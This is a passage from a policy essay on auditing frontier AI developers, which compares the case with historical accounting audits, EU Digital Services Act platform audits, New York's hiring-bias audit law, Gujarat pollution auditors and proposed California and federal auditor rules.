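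Without agreed rules, two honest accountants could calculate different profits from the same sales. Suppose a shop buys 100 lamps at $10 each, then 100 more at $14, and sells 100 at $20. Its profit is $1,000 if it assumes it sold the older lamps, but $600 if it assumes it sold the newer ones. American companies may still use either method, but they have to disclose their choice and justify any change. A similar rule for AI tests would require the developer to disclose its set-up and justify any change, though it would not settle whether 3% or 14% is the better figure in the constructed example.

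Auditors' methods were just as unsettled. McKesson & Robbins was a large drug company whose president, F. Donald Coster, was really a convicted swindler called Philip Musica. He and three of his brothers faked a trade in crude drugs that were supposedly stored in Canadian warehouses. At the end of 1937 the company reported assets of more than $87 million, but about $19 million of that did not exist, consisting of roughly $10 million in inventory and $9 million owed by customers.

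Price Waterhouse had audited the company for more than ten years. Its staff checked the paperwork, which the brothers had forged, but did not inspect the Canadian stock or write to the customers, which normal practice at the time did not require. The company's treasurer, Julian Thompson, uncovered the fraud in 1938.

Within months, in 1939, the institute told auditors to attend stock counts and to ask customers to confirm their debts, wherever this was practicable and reasonable. The SEC's 1940 report on the case also blamed Price Waterhouse for a lack of vigilance, so better rules alone might not have caught Musica. From 1941 the SEC made auditors state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards", although the profession had not yet agreed on what those were. Its members did not approve a list until 1948, 15 years after the first of the audit laws. The Illinois legislature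 has now used the same phrase for AI audits, also before auditors have agreed on the standards.

Accounting rules took longer still. Accountants had no independent, full-time body to write them until 1973, and no single official code until 2009.

This history is a fair argument for starting AI audits before everyone agrees on a measure. Auditors who had to sign certificates every year needed common rules, and the SEC could have imposed its own if the profession had done nothing. But it took a huge fraud to make auditors count the stock, and 15 years is a long time in a field where developers release new models every few months.

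The reforms of 1939 also suggest that AI auditors should first seek evidence that doesn't come from the developer. Price Waterhouse had relied on documents from the people who were deceiving it, while a stock count or a customer's letter would have given it independent evidence. An AI auditor can repeat a test itself, and ask contractors and cloud providers to confirm how much testing they carried out or hosted.

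### What accountants already had

The comparison with the 1930s makes AI auditing look better than it is, because accountants started with a common unit. They could add up a company's lamps, lorries and debts in dollars, but nobody has a unit for adding a model's success at hacking to its success at designing a pathogen.

They also had double-entry bookkeeping, which Italian merchants were using by the 15th century. A shop that sells a lamp on credit records $20 of sales and $20 that the customer owes. If the customer is a business, its own books should show the same debt. An auditor can therefore look for a false entry in several places, whereas an AI test run may leave a record only in the developer's logs.

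False accounts also tend to be discovered eventually, because a company that reports imaginary profits runs short of cash. A developer's mistake about a rare catastrophe could stay hidden for much longer. If a model has a 1% chance each year of causing one and its developer claims the chance is zero, the developer will seem right in 99 years out of 100.

Unlike AI safety audits today, company audits were already common when Congress made them compulsory and put them under a public supervisor. The economist George Benston later found that more than nine in ten companies on the New York Stock Exchange had their accounts audited by 1934.

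These advantages helped accountants more with questions of fact, such as whether the inventory existed, than with questions of judgment, such as what old inventory was worth. Accountants argued about the questions of judgment for decades despite having a common unit. So the American experience is more encouraging for audits of AI test records than for auditors' opinions on acceptable risk.

### Platforms that supply their own benchmarks

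The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Some of their duties are specific, such as telling a user who reports illegal content what the platform decided. Others are very broad, such as the duty under Articles 34 and 35 to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights, public debate and public health. The act does not define a unit for measuring these risks or an acceptable level of risk.

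Platforms publish a great deal of information about themselves, but researchers have often questioned whether it is reliable and complete, according to Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026). The act's yearly audits are meant to address this. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets detailed rules for these audits and adds to the platforms' general duty to cooperate.

As written, the rules give the auditor excellent access. A platform should send the necessary documents and explanations before the work starts, and the auditor can ask at any time for anything else it needs, including interviews, algorithms, test environments and relevant data held by contractors. The platform must not influence the auditor's choice of methods or tests. An AI auditor with these rights could have asked the developer in the example to run both set-ups in front of it.

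The standard the auditor applies is much weaker, because the platform supplies it. The European Commission expects each platform to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and expects the auditor to base its criteria on them. For example, a platform might aim to answer 80% of complaints within 30 days. If it answers 85% in that time but the auditor considers 30 days too slow, the auditor can criticise the benchmark but should conclude "positive with comments", not "negative".

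The auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each duty, and needs reasonable assurance whichever it chooses. Comments are supposed to suggest improvements, not to report a breach. The auditor then gives an overall opinion, which is negative if any conclusion is negative. If the auditor could not audit something, it must explain why.

Some of the first reports disclosed the platforms' benchmarks, so readers can at least judge those benchmarks for themselves. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists this disclosure among the reports' useful features.

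### Two rounds of platform audits

Platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024 and their second in late 2025. The figures below come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it is not neutral. The whole numbers for the first round are calculated from KPMG's percentages.

| | First round | Second round |
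|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Individual conclusions: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual conclusions: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual conclusions: negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative reports in the first round. That count probably includes the two reports without an overall opinion, because Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026) say in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* that every report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion. The platforms Temu and XNXX had not published their first audits by December 2025.

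The overall opinions look alarming mainly because one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. If an auditor checks 50 duties and each has an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%. A platform that breaks one minor rule also gets the same overall grade as one that breaks 20 important ones. The conclusions on individual duties are more informative, but the percentages in the table seem to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. A fall in negative conclusions could partly mean that auditors failed to reach a conclusion more often.

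Auditors were willing to find breaches of specific duties. In the second round, 43% of audit reports had a negative conclusion on the rule that a platform must promptly tell people its decision on content they reported and how they can contest it. An auditor can check this by sampling users' reports and looking for the replies.

The auditors were much less critical of how platforms handled systemic risk. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that only one platform, X, received any negative conclusions under Articles 34 and 35. Most auditors checked whether a platform had documented a process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure, but rarely judged whether the countermeasures were good enough.

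For instance, a platform must carry out an extra risk assessment before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on its risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. Albert found that they avoided deciding how large an impact is "critical", which they would have had to do before saying that a platform should have assessed a particular feature.

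Auditors probably found a breach easier to establish when the rule was clear, although platforms may instead have been better at managing systemic risks than at replying to users. An auditor of AI developers would probably act similarly, reporting a missing test result with confidence but rating a company's general approach to catastrophic risk "positive with comments".

### Different auditors, different answers

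FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, was the exception. X claimed to have assessed the risks of its data practices but did not produce the assessment. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI also objected that X treated this policy only as a way to reduce risk, when it might also create risk. FTI concluded that X had not met parts of Articles 34 and 35. It gave no conclusion on the duty to keep the supporting documents because it could not verify that X had kept them.

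EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits in that round. They belong to an industry group, the European Contact Group, which advised auditors in many cases not to reach a conclusion on a duty the Commission was already investigating. The group reasoned that the Commission might hold important evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. As a result, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received disclaimers on systemic risk.

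The group's reason is not very convincing. An auditor rarely sees everything, and it usually responds by explaining what it did see. If an AI auditor followed the same advice, an investigation by a state attorney general would stop it from giving an opinion on the conduct under investigation.

X rejected FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the rules. For the second round it hired BDO, another member of the group, which withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. The second report gave the public less information about X's systemic risks than the first. The act allows platforms to change auditors, and the change alone does not prove that X wanted a more lenient one.

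Auditors also treated similar facts differently in their overall opinions. According to KPMG, X's second-round conclusions were all positive or positive with comments, but X's auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. Facebook's and Instagram's auditors gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

A lack of evidence caused other gaps. Zalando's auditors never found its internal controls good enough to rely on, so they tested its conduct directly. On many duties, they still had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first round but the highest share of negative conclusions of any platform in the second, with the same auditor. Some of that change may come from KPMG's method, because KPMG applied the audit opinion Wikipedia received on each article of the law to every separate duty within that article.

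It is hard to tell what the Commission has done with the audits. KPMG counts 58 formal requests for information to platforms and 15 investigations, two of which ended in binding promises and one in a fine. TikTok's promises included a public archive of its advertisements. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, but it had opened that investigation in December 2023, almost a year before FTI's report came out. The audits may have helped officials in ways that are not public. By the end of 2025, though, the Commission had not formally said whether auditors may withhold an opinion during an investigation.

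So good access did not make up for the missing standard. The results apply less to the FRONTIER Act's IVOs, which would not use the company's benchmarks, than to compliance audits like the one in Illinois, where the developer writes much of the framework that the auditor applies.

### New York's formula for hiring bias

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a yearly independent "bias audit" of certain automated tools that employers use to choose people for jobs or promotions. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

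The city prescribes the measure, called the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, federal officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a hiring method may be discriminating and deserves a closer look. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might break others.

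For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss bias in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, but the top 20 candidates are 15 men and 5 women. The official ratio is 1.0, which means the groups have equal rates. If the employer interviews only the top 20, the ratio in practice is 0.33. A fixed metric therefore needs the same check for validity as any AI safety test.

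Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave open how auditors get access to the software, what evidence they collect and how they interpret the results.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how easily a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports (5% of the sample) and 13 notices to candidates (3%). The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

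These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment. In practice, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only the one that relies on it more heavily needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

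Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or never needed one. Their sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so other employers may behave differently. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The published results looked good, with only 9 of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have kept them private. Several auditors told researchers about clients that had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed an audit from its website that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. An employer's lawyers might well prefer to withhold a bad audit, because the maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination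 lawsuit could cost far more.

AI audit laws are less exposed to this problem when determining which developers need an audit, because they use computing power and revenue, which are much harder to dispute than "substantially assists". But a developer has similar freedom if it can decide which tests belong to its safety framework.

### Auditors who could not get the data

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Most of the auditors approved of the law's aims but did not think it had created an effective audit.

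The auditors' biggest practical problem was that the law put its duties on employers, while software vendors held much of the data. Vendors worried about trade secrets and sensitive information, and their confidentiality agreements with employers also made it harder to share data. One auditor described having to be "aggressive" with a vendor. Some employers had not recorded candidates' sex or race. One employer assumed that half its applicants were women because half the country's population was, which made the resulting ratio worthless.

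Auditors also had great freedom to choose which records to use. One admitted that if auditors acted in bad faith, "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor denied doing so, but a reader of the published audit could not easily tell.

The interviewees did not agree on what an auditor was. Some helped companies prepare for an audit, some calculated the ratios, some advised on how to reduce bias, and others certified that somebody else had done the audit properly. Groves and colleagues also heard of employers that used their own staff and argued that another department counted as independent. The interviews cannot show how common these practices were, because fewer than half of the 42 people invited took part.

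The access problem would be smaller in an AI safety audit, because the frontier developer usually owns the model and the test records. The problem would return whenever a contractor ran the tests.

### How a fixed formula gave uncertain answers

A later study showed that the formula itself caused problems. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding of 9 low ratios in 386, because each audit contains many ratios and the 53% includes any audit with at least one low ratio. The later sample was also much larger.

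In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible because the formula divides by the highest group's rate. Auditors had disagreed about which groups to include when finding that rate. If professionals can apply a simple division differently, they will also differ over an AI test with dozens of settings.

Missing data mattered even more. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. The method that Gerchick and colleagues used can be illustrated by adding 20 people of unknown sex to the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women. If all 20 are women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate is 40 out of 120 and their impact ratio is 0.67. If all 20 are women whom the tool advanced, the rate is 60 out of 120 and the ratio is 1.0. With complete data, the published ratio of 0.8 could therefore change to one that shows clear evidence of bias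 or one that shows none.

When the researchers applied this method to the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since it puts everyone with missing data into a single group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

The rules let an auditor use artificial "test data" if there are too few records of real candidates, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In some cases the auditor generated the scores with a random-number function, so the audit could follow the formula perfectly and still reveal nothing about the tool.

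### The Comptroller's review

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, but it relied mainly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. His staff checked 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had found only one problem among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DCI carries out these bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

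According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's office called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's checks. The 17 cases were only potential violations, and 32 companies are a small sample of New York's employers. Even so, the gap is hard to explain unless the department was missing things that another public body could see. The department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

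Complaints are a particularly poor basis for enforcing this kind of law. A rejected candidate usually doesn't know that software rejected her, just as an AI developer's customer would not know about an unpublished test. A regulator therefore has to look for such cases itself.

| Regime | Duty to answer | Agreed measure | Enforcement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company accounts, 1933–48 | None in the two acts, but a company needed certified accounts to sell new securities | Dollars and double-entry books; few settled rules at first | The SEC, with power to write the rules itself | A major fraud in 1938; agreed auditing standards after 15 years |
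| EU Digital Services Act | Strong: documents, staff, systems and contractors' data | None for systemic risk; platforms supply benchmarks | The Commission, with fines of up to 6% of turnover | Many findings on specific duties; few negative ones on systemic risk |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Weak: vendors hold much of the data and have no duty under the law | The impact ratio, with no required minimum | A city department that relied mainly on complaints | Few published audits; inconsistent ratios and missing data |

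## Whether auditors will use their powers

The auditor in the constructed example has a legal reason to report that the developer left out the 14% result but a commercial reason to keep quiet. The developer chose the auditor, pays it and can hire another next year. If the auditor has three clients, which is plausible with so few frontier developers, calling one of them misleading could cost it a third of its income.

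The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act both bar a developer from paying its auditor a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still look for a more lenient auditor next time.

Auditors who charge nothing also face this pressure. METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but it needs OpenAI's permission to investigate anything at OpenAI again. Whatever OpenAI's reason for dismissing METR's main contact, the dismissal can only have made that dependence more obvious.

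But auditors also have a reason to use their powers, which is to protect their reputation. Arthur Andersen, which had about 85,000 staff, collapsed within months in 2002 after the Enron scandal, because companies no longer wanted its signature on their accounts. The risk of a similar collapse only deters auditors who expect their failures to be discovered soon.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

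The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported them to the state's pollution control board. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board on a two-year experiment, which they described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They left about half of the 473 plants in the experiment under the old rules. For the rest, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then went back to some of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, a step called a back-check. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks earned more.

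Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which is where a false reading is most useful to the client.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones. This suggests that the old rules, rather than a few dishonest firms, had caused much of the lying. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

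The researchers tested the changes as a package, so the experiment doesn't clearly show which of random assignment, central payment and back-checks helped most. They also ran it in a market where false reports were routine. Auditors of AI developers may be more honest, in which case the changes would improve their reports less.

### What would work for AI audits

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, because there are few frontier developers, they are rich, and a public body could collect the money from them.

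Assigning auditors to developers at random would break the link between an auditor's leniency and its chance of being hired again next year, even with only three auditors to choose from. It would be harder to do, because an auditor needs months to learn a developer's systems and some auditors will have conflicts of interest with some developers. A legislature could deal with the first problem by assigning each auditor for three years, without renewal, and barring the developer from dismissing it without the regulator's consent.

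Back-checks would work well for some facts. A second team could reread a sample of transcripts or repeat the 200 runs. But if it only repeated the auditor's steps, it would confirm the 3% figure and miss the second set-up, as the auditor did. The engineers in Gujarat knew which chimney to measure, but a team back-checking an AI audit would also have to do its own search of the computing records for tests the auditor had overlooked.

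Paying auditors for accuracy makes sense only when the question has a right answer. A regulator could reward an auditor for counting successes correctly, but not for its opinion on acceptable risk, because no later measurement would show whether that opinion was correct.

The factories also had a strong reason to respond to honest reports, because the pollution board could close a plant. A developer facing a maximum fine of $3 million in Illinois might not change anything in response to one.

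### California's register

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. Neither requires any company to have an audit.

The first, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the AI controls a company needs to comply with California law must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must list their certifications, the standards they use and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. The agency does not have to test their competence, but it can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General.

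The law bars an auditor from accepting an audit if it has a financial or business relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence, but reasonable pay from the client does not count by itself. The auditor also may not audit its own work, or use anyone who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, had a material role in the subject of the audit.

An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are working on the audit. An auditor could therefore sign a clean report and start discussing a job with the client a few days later. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for moves in both directions, and California should have kept the 12-month ban.

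AB 1405 improves on Illinois in one respect, by requiring auditors to describe in their reports any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. But the report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require the client to publish it. Licensed accountants can meet the rules on reports and independence by following their own professional standards, which should make it easier for large accounting firms to enter the market.

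Under the second law, SB 813, the agency can designate auditors with proven expertise as IVOs. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), clients can pay an IVO at market rates if the pay does not depend on the results. Each IVO must tell the agency and the legislature every year about its methods and any funding changes that bear on its independence. The agency must also create procedures for suspending or dropping an IVO, and these must take account of misrepresentations, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

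A developer would get only a modest legal benefit from an audit. If someone sues it over harm caused by its AI, an audit performed under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Under the first version of the bill, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would instead have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have given developers a good reason to buy certificates, but also to buy them from the least demanding certifier.

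The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, opposed SB 813 in August. It complained that the bill set no minimum experience for IVOs and did not require independent validation of their methods, although a state designation would make them look credible to customers and courts. The criticism is fair, and the agency could answer it by setting strict criteria. The group would prefer that companies assess their own risks, but nobody would learn about the second set-up that way. Its members include OpenAI, which would be a client for such audits, and EY, an accounting firm that could conduct them.

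Registers also cost money. The agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the 2025 version of AB 1405, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

### Verifiers inside the companies

Newsom made some of these deadlines earlier on September 18 with Executive Order N-9-26. The agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027. A law firm's guide on Mondaq gives two dates for opening the register, May 1 and December 1, 2027, but either would be more than a year before the original deadline.

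The order also required the agency to consult national experts and send the governor recommendations by November 16, 2026. The recommendations were to address whether IVOs should work on site at frontier developers and independently verify the developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. Making this compulsory would turn a voluntary label into an audit duty, possibly a stricter one than Illinois has. MLex (2026) expected other states to follow California in 2027.

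An auditor who works in the developer's building can notice things that no document request would reveal, such as a remark at lunch about a second set-up. But after years in the same office, the auditor may start to share the developer's assumptions. Banking supervisors have had this problem. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had asked to review its work, found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks they oversaw. California could reduce the risk by rotating on-site auditors every year or two and having the IVO, not the developer, choose them.

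### Licences that depend on results

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would regulate its IVOs more heavily than California does. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the whole AI industry, not only of its client. It would also have to report its funding sources and check its staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The Under Secretary of Commerce would set the rules on how developers pay IVOs, and would have to decide how an organisation that earns all its income from AI developers can be independent of their industry.

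The strongest incentive is the risk of losing a licence. The Under Secretary's regulations would have to require that an IVO's licence be revoked if models it had verified failed to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure happened because the developer ignored the advice.

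This rewards an IVO for putting bad news in writing. In the example, an IVO that reported the 14% result and recommended better safeguards would be protected if the developer did nothing and an attack followed, while one that kept quiet would risk its whole business. IVOs may respond by recommending every safeguard they can think of, as doctors who fear lawsuits order unnecessary tests. This is less dangerous than IVOs keeping quiet, and a regulator could check for it by comparing the advice of different IVOs.

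The threat of losing a licence would be weaker if there were only two or three IVOs, because revoking one might leave several developers without a verifier, so officials would hesitate. American prosecutors faced a similar choice in 2005, when KPMG admitted selling illegal tax shelters. Andersen's collapse had left only four large accounting firms, and the Justice Department settled for a $456 million payment and a deferred prosecution instead of risking the loss of another.

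The bill has no fine for an IVO that lies in a report. The IVO could lose its licence or face an injunction, and the lie might be a crime under general federal law. Congress should add a fine, because losing a licence is too severe for a small lie and may be too disruptive even when the lie is serious.

### Immunity from lawsuits

People harmed by a catastrophe could almost never sue the IVO. The bill would protect a licensed IVO from all federal and state claims for losses resulting from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed, except claims for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct".

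The bill borrows this term from a law that protects makers of vaccines and treatments in public health emergencies. It covers someone who acts intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knows there is no justification, and disregards an obvious risk that is very likely to outweigh any benefit. The injured person would have to prove this with clear and convincing evidence. They could not demand the IVO's documents until a judge had ruled on any motion to dismiss. An IVO that had followed the bill and the Under Secretary's rules would win automatically.

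Suppose an IVO accepts the 3% figure without asking about other tests. Criminals then use the model to shut down a power grid, causing $5 billion of damage but no injuries. The grid's owner could sue the developer but not the IVO. If 60 people died, their families would have to prove that the IVO meant to do wrong, not just that it was lazy.

The case for immunity is that no auditor could bear the possible losses. A specialist organisation with $20 million could not survive a $1 billion claim and might not be able to insure against one. Without some protection, the most careful organisations might refuse the work and leave it to firms with little to lose.

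Unlimited liability would also be a weak incentive for a small IVO. Suppose an extra check costs $500,000 and lowers the chance of a $2 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The check prevents $2 million of expected harm, so the IVO should do it. The table shows how much the check would reduce the expected payout to victims.

| Rule | Most that victims could recover from the IVO or its insurer | Reduction in expected payout |
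|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Nothing | Nothing |
| Unlimited liability, no insurance | $20 million | $20,000 |
| Liability with compulsory insurance of $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 million |

Only the insured IVO has a financial reason to pay for the check, and only if its insurer notices the check and lowers the premium. Insurers may refuse to sell a $1 billion policy, but a smaller policy would still give someone other than the developer a reason to inspect the IVO's work.

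The case against immunity is that it goes well beyond what this problem requires. It protects reckless IVOs as well as those that make an honest mistake, and it leaves victims with nobody to sue if the developer is bankrupt. Unlike the vaccine law, the bill provides no compensation fund. Fathom, which promotes the IVO model, praises verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the July text, that accountability would come mainly from the risk of losing a licence.

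The immunity applies to losses from a catastrophe, so it also would not clearly stop a developer from suing an IVO over sales lost because of a critical report. This is the lawsuit most likely to make an auditor timid, so a lenient IVO would be better protected than a tough one.

Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower safe harbour that would protect good-faith auditing only if the auditor followed established best practice, and would avoid leaving a gap in liability. Congress could combine this with a cap on liability. Germany limits a statutory auditor's liability for ordinary negligence to €16 million when the client is a listed company, but removes the limit for gross negligence. A similar rule would keep an honest mistake from bankrupting a careful IVO, while leaving a reckless IVO fully liable. The same law should protect auditors from clients who sue over reports made in good faith.

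### Who should pay the auditor

Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The most direct way would be a levy, in which the regulator would charge each developer according to its revenue, pool the money and use it to pay the auditors it assigns. If eight audits cost $3 million each, the pool would need $24 million a year. If the developer in the example, with its $10 billion turnover, earned 5% of all the developers' combined revenue, it would pay $1.2 million, or 0.012% of its turnover.

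The FRONTIER Act would already charge large developers a small levy to fund its registration system. Congress could extend the levy to cover audits. The main objection is that officials might assign a lenient auditor to a company they favoured, or a hostile one to a company they disliked. A random draw from a list of qualified auditors would make this harder.

American politicians have considered assigning evaluators to companies before, in the case of credit ratings. Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them, and in the years before the 2008 financial crisis those agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain complex financial products. The final law replaced this with a study, and the SEC never created the board. Companies that benefit from choosing who evaluates them will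 probably lobby hard to keep that choice.

Insurers could also hire the auditors. An insurer that has to pay for an accident wants to know about the 14% result, whereas a developer may prefer that nobody does. But an insurer has no financial reason to care about losses above the policy's limit, so this approach would suit moderate accidents better than catastrophes. Some insurers have also asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks altogether.

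### Auditing the auditors

American accountants largely policed themselves until the Enron scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that registers auditors of listed companies, writes their standards, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. The SEC appoints its members and approves its rules. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so it does not rely on funding from the auditors it inspects. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, however.

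Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, which would need government approval for its standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some evidence suggests that inspections make auditors more willing to report bad news. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign firms listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it could not, because some countries refused to allow inspections. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. The countries that allowed inspections may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is less reliable than the Gujarat experiment.

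Audit firms can also capture the inspectors who oversee them. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff, learned from leaks which of its audits the board would inspect, and revised some of its paperwork. The SEC fined it $50 million in 2019. An AI oversight body would have to hire from the same small group of experts as the auditors and developers, so it would need strict rules on job moves between them.

The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary most of the necessary powers but would not require regular inspections of IVOs. IVOs would have to keep their supporting materials for five years, and with so few IVOs, officials could examine one file from each every year. The bill would not require compliance auditors to have a licence, so nobody would regularly check the audits that most resemble those in Illinois.

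### How many auditors there are

No authority has published a list of the companies that will need an Illinois audit in 2028. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are likely candidates. Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and some Chinese companies could join them, depending on how much computing power they use to train their models and whether they operate in Illinois. A reasonable guess is 5 to 12 developers.

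Apollo Research's work at OpenAI gives a rough idea of the staff required. Six people for four months is two person-years, and their access covers only part of the company. Twelve audits of that size a year would need 24 person-years. Large accounting firms could easily supply that many people, but few of their staff can judge whether a model cheated on a cyber test. Most of the specialists who can are in small organisations. METR, one of the best known, received about $17 million in 2024 from the Audacious Project, which collects money from philanthropists. That would pay for about 17 audits at $1 million each, the minimum estimate for an audit deep enough to catch selective reporting.

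Large companies are already entering the field. Accenture owns Faculty, which Anthropic is paying to test its safeguards, and one of Brundage's co-authors was from the product-testing company UL Solutions. Losing one audit client would not bankrupt such companies, which should make them more willing to use their powers. But they may have other business with the developer to protect. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to sell Anthropic's Claude models to large companies, which could be worth far more to Accenture than any audit fee. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act now stops auditors from selling most consulting services to listed companies they audit, and AI audit laws should do the same.

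Conflict-of-interest rules will make the shortage worse at first. Under AB 1405, an auditor could not judge a test or control that it had helped to design for the client. The rule is sensible, but it could exclude some of the organisations now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic, which know those companies best. The FRONTIER Act would ease the problem by letting an IVO subcontract to specialists, who would have to follow the same conflict rules. For example, a large firm could hold the licence and manage the audit while a small laboratory read the transcripts.

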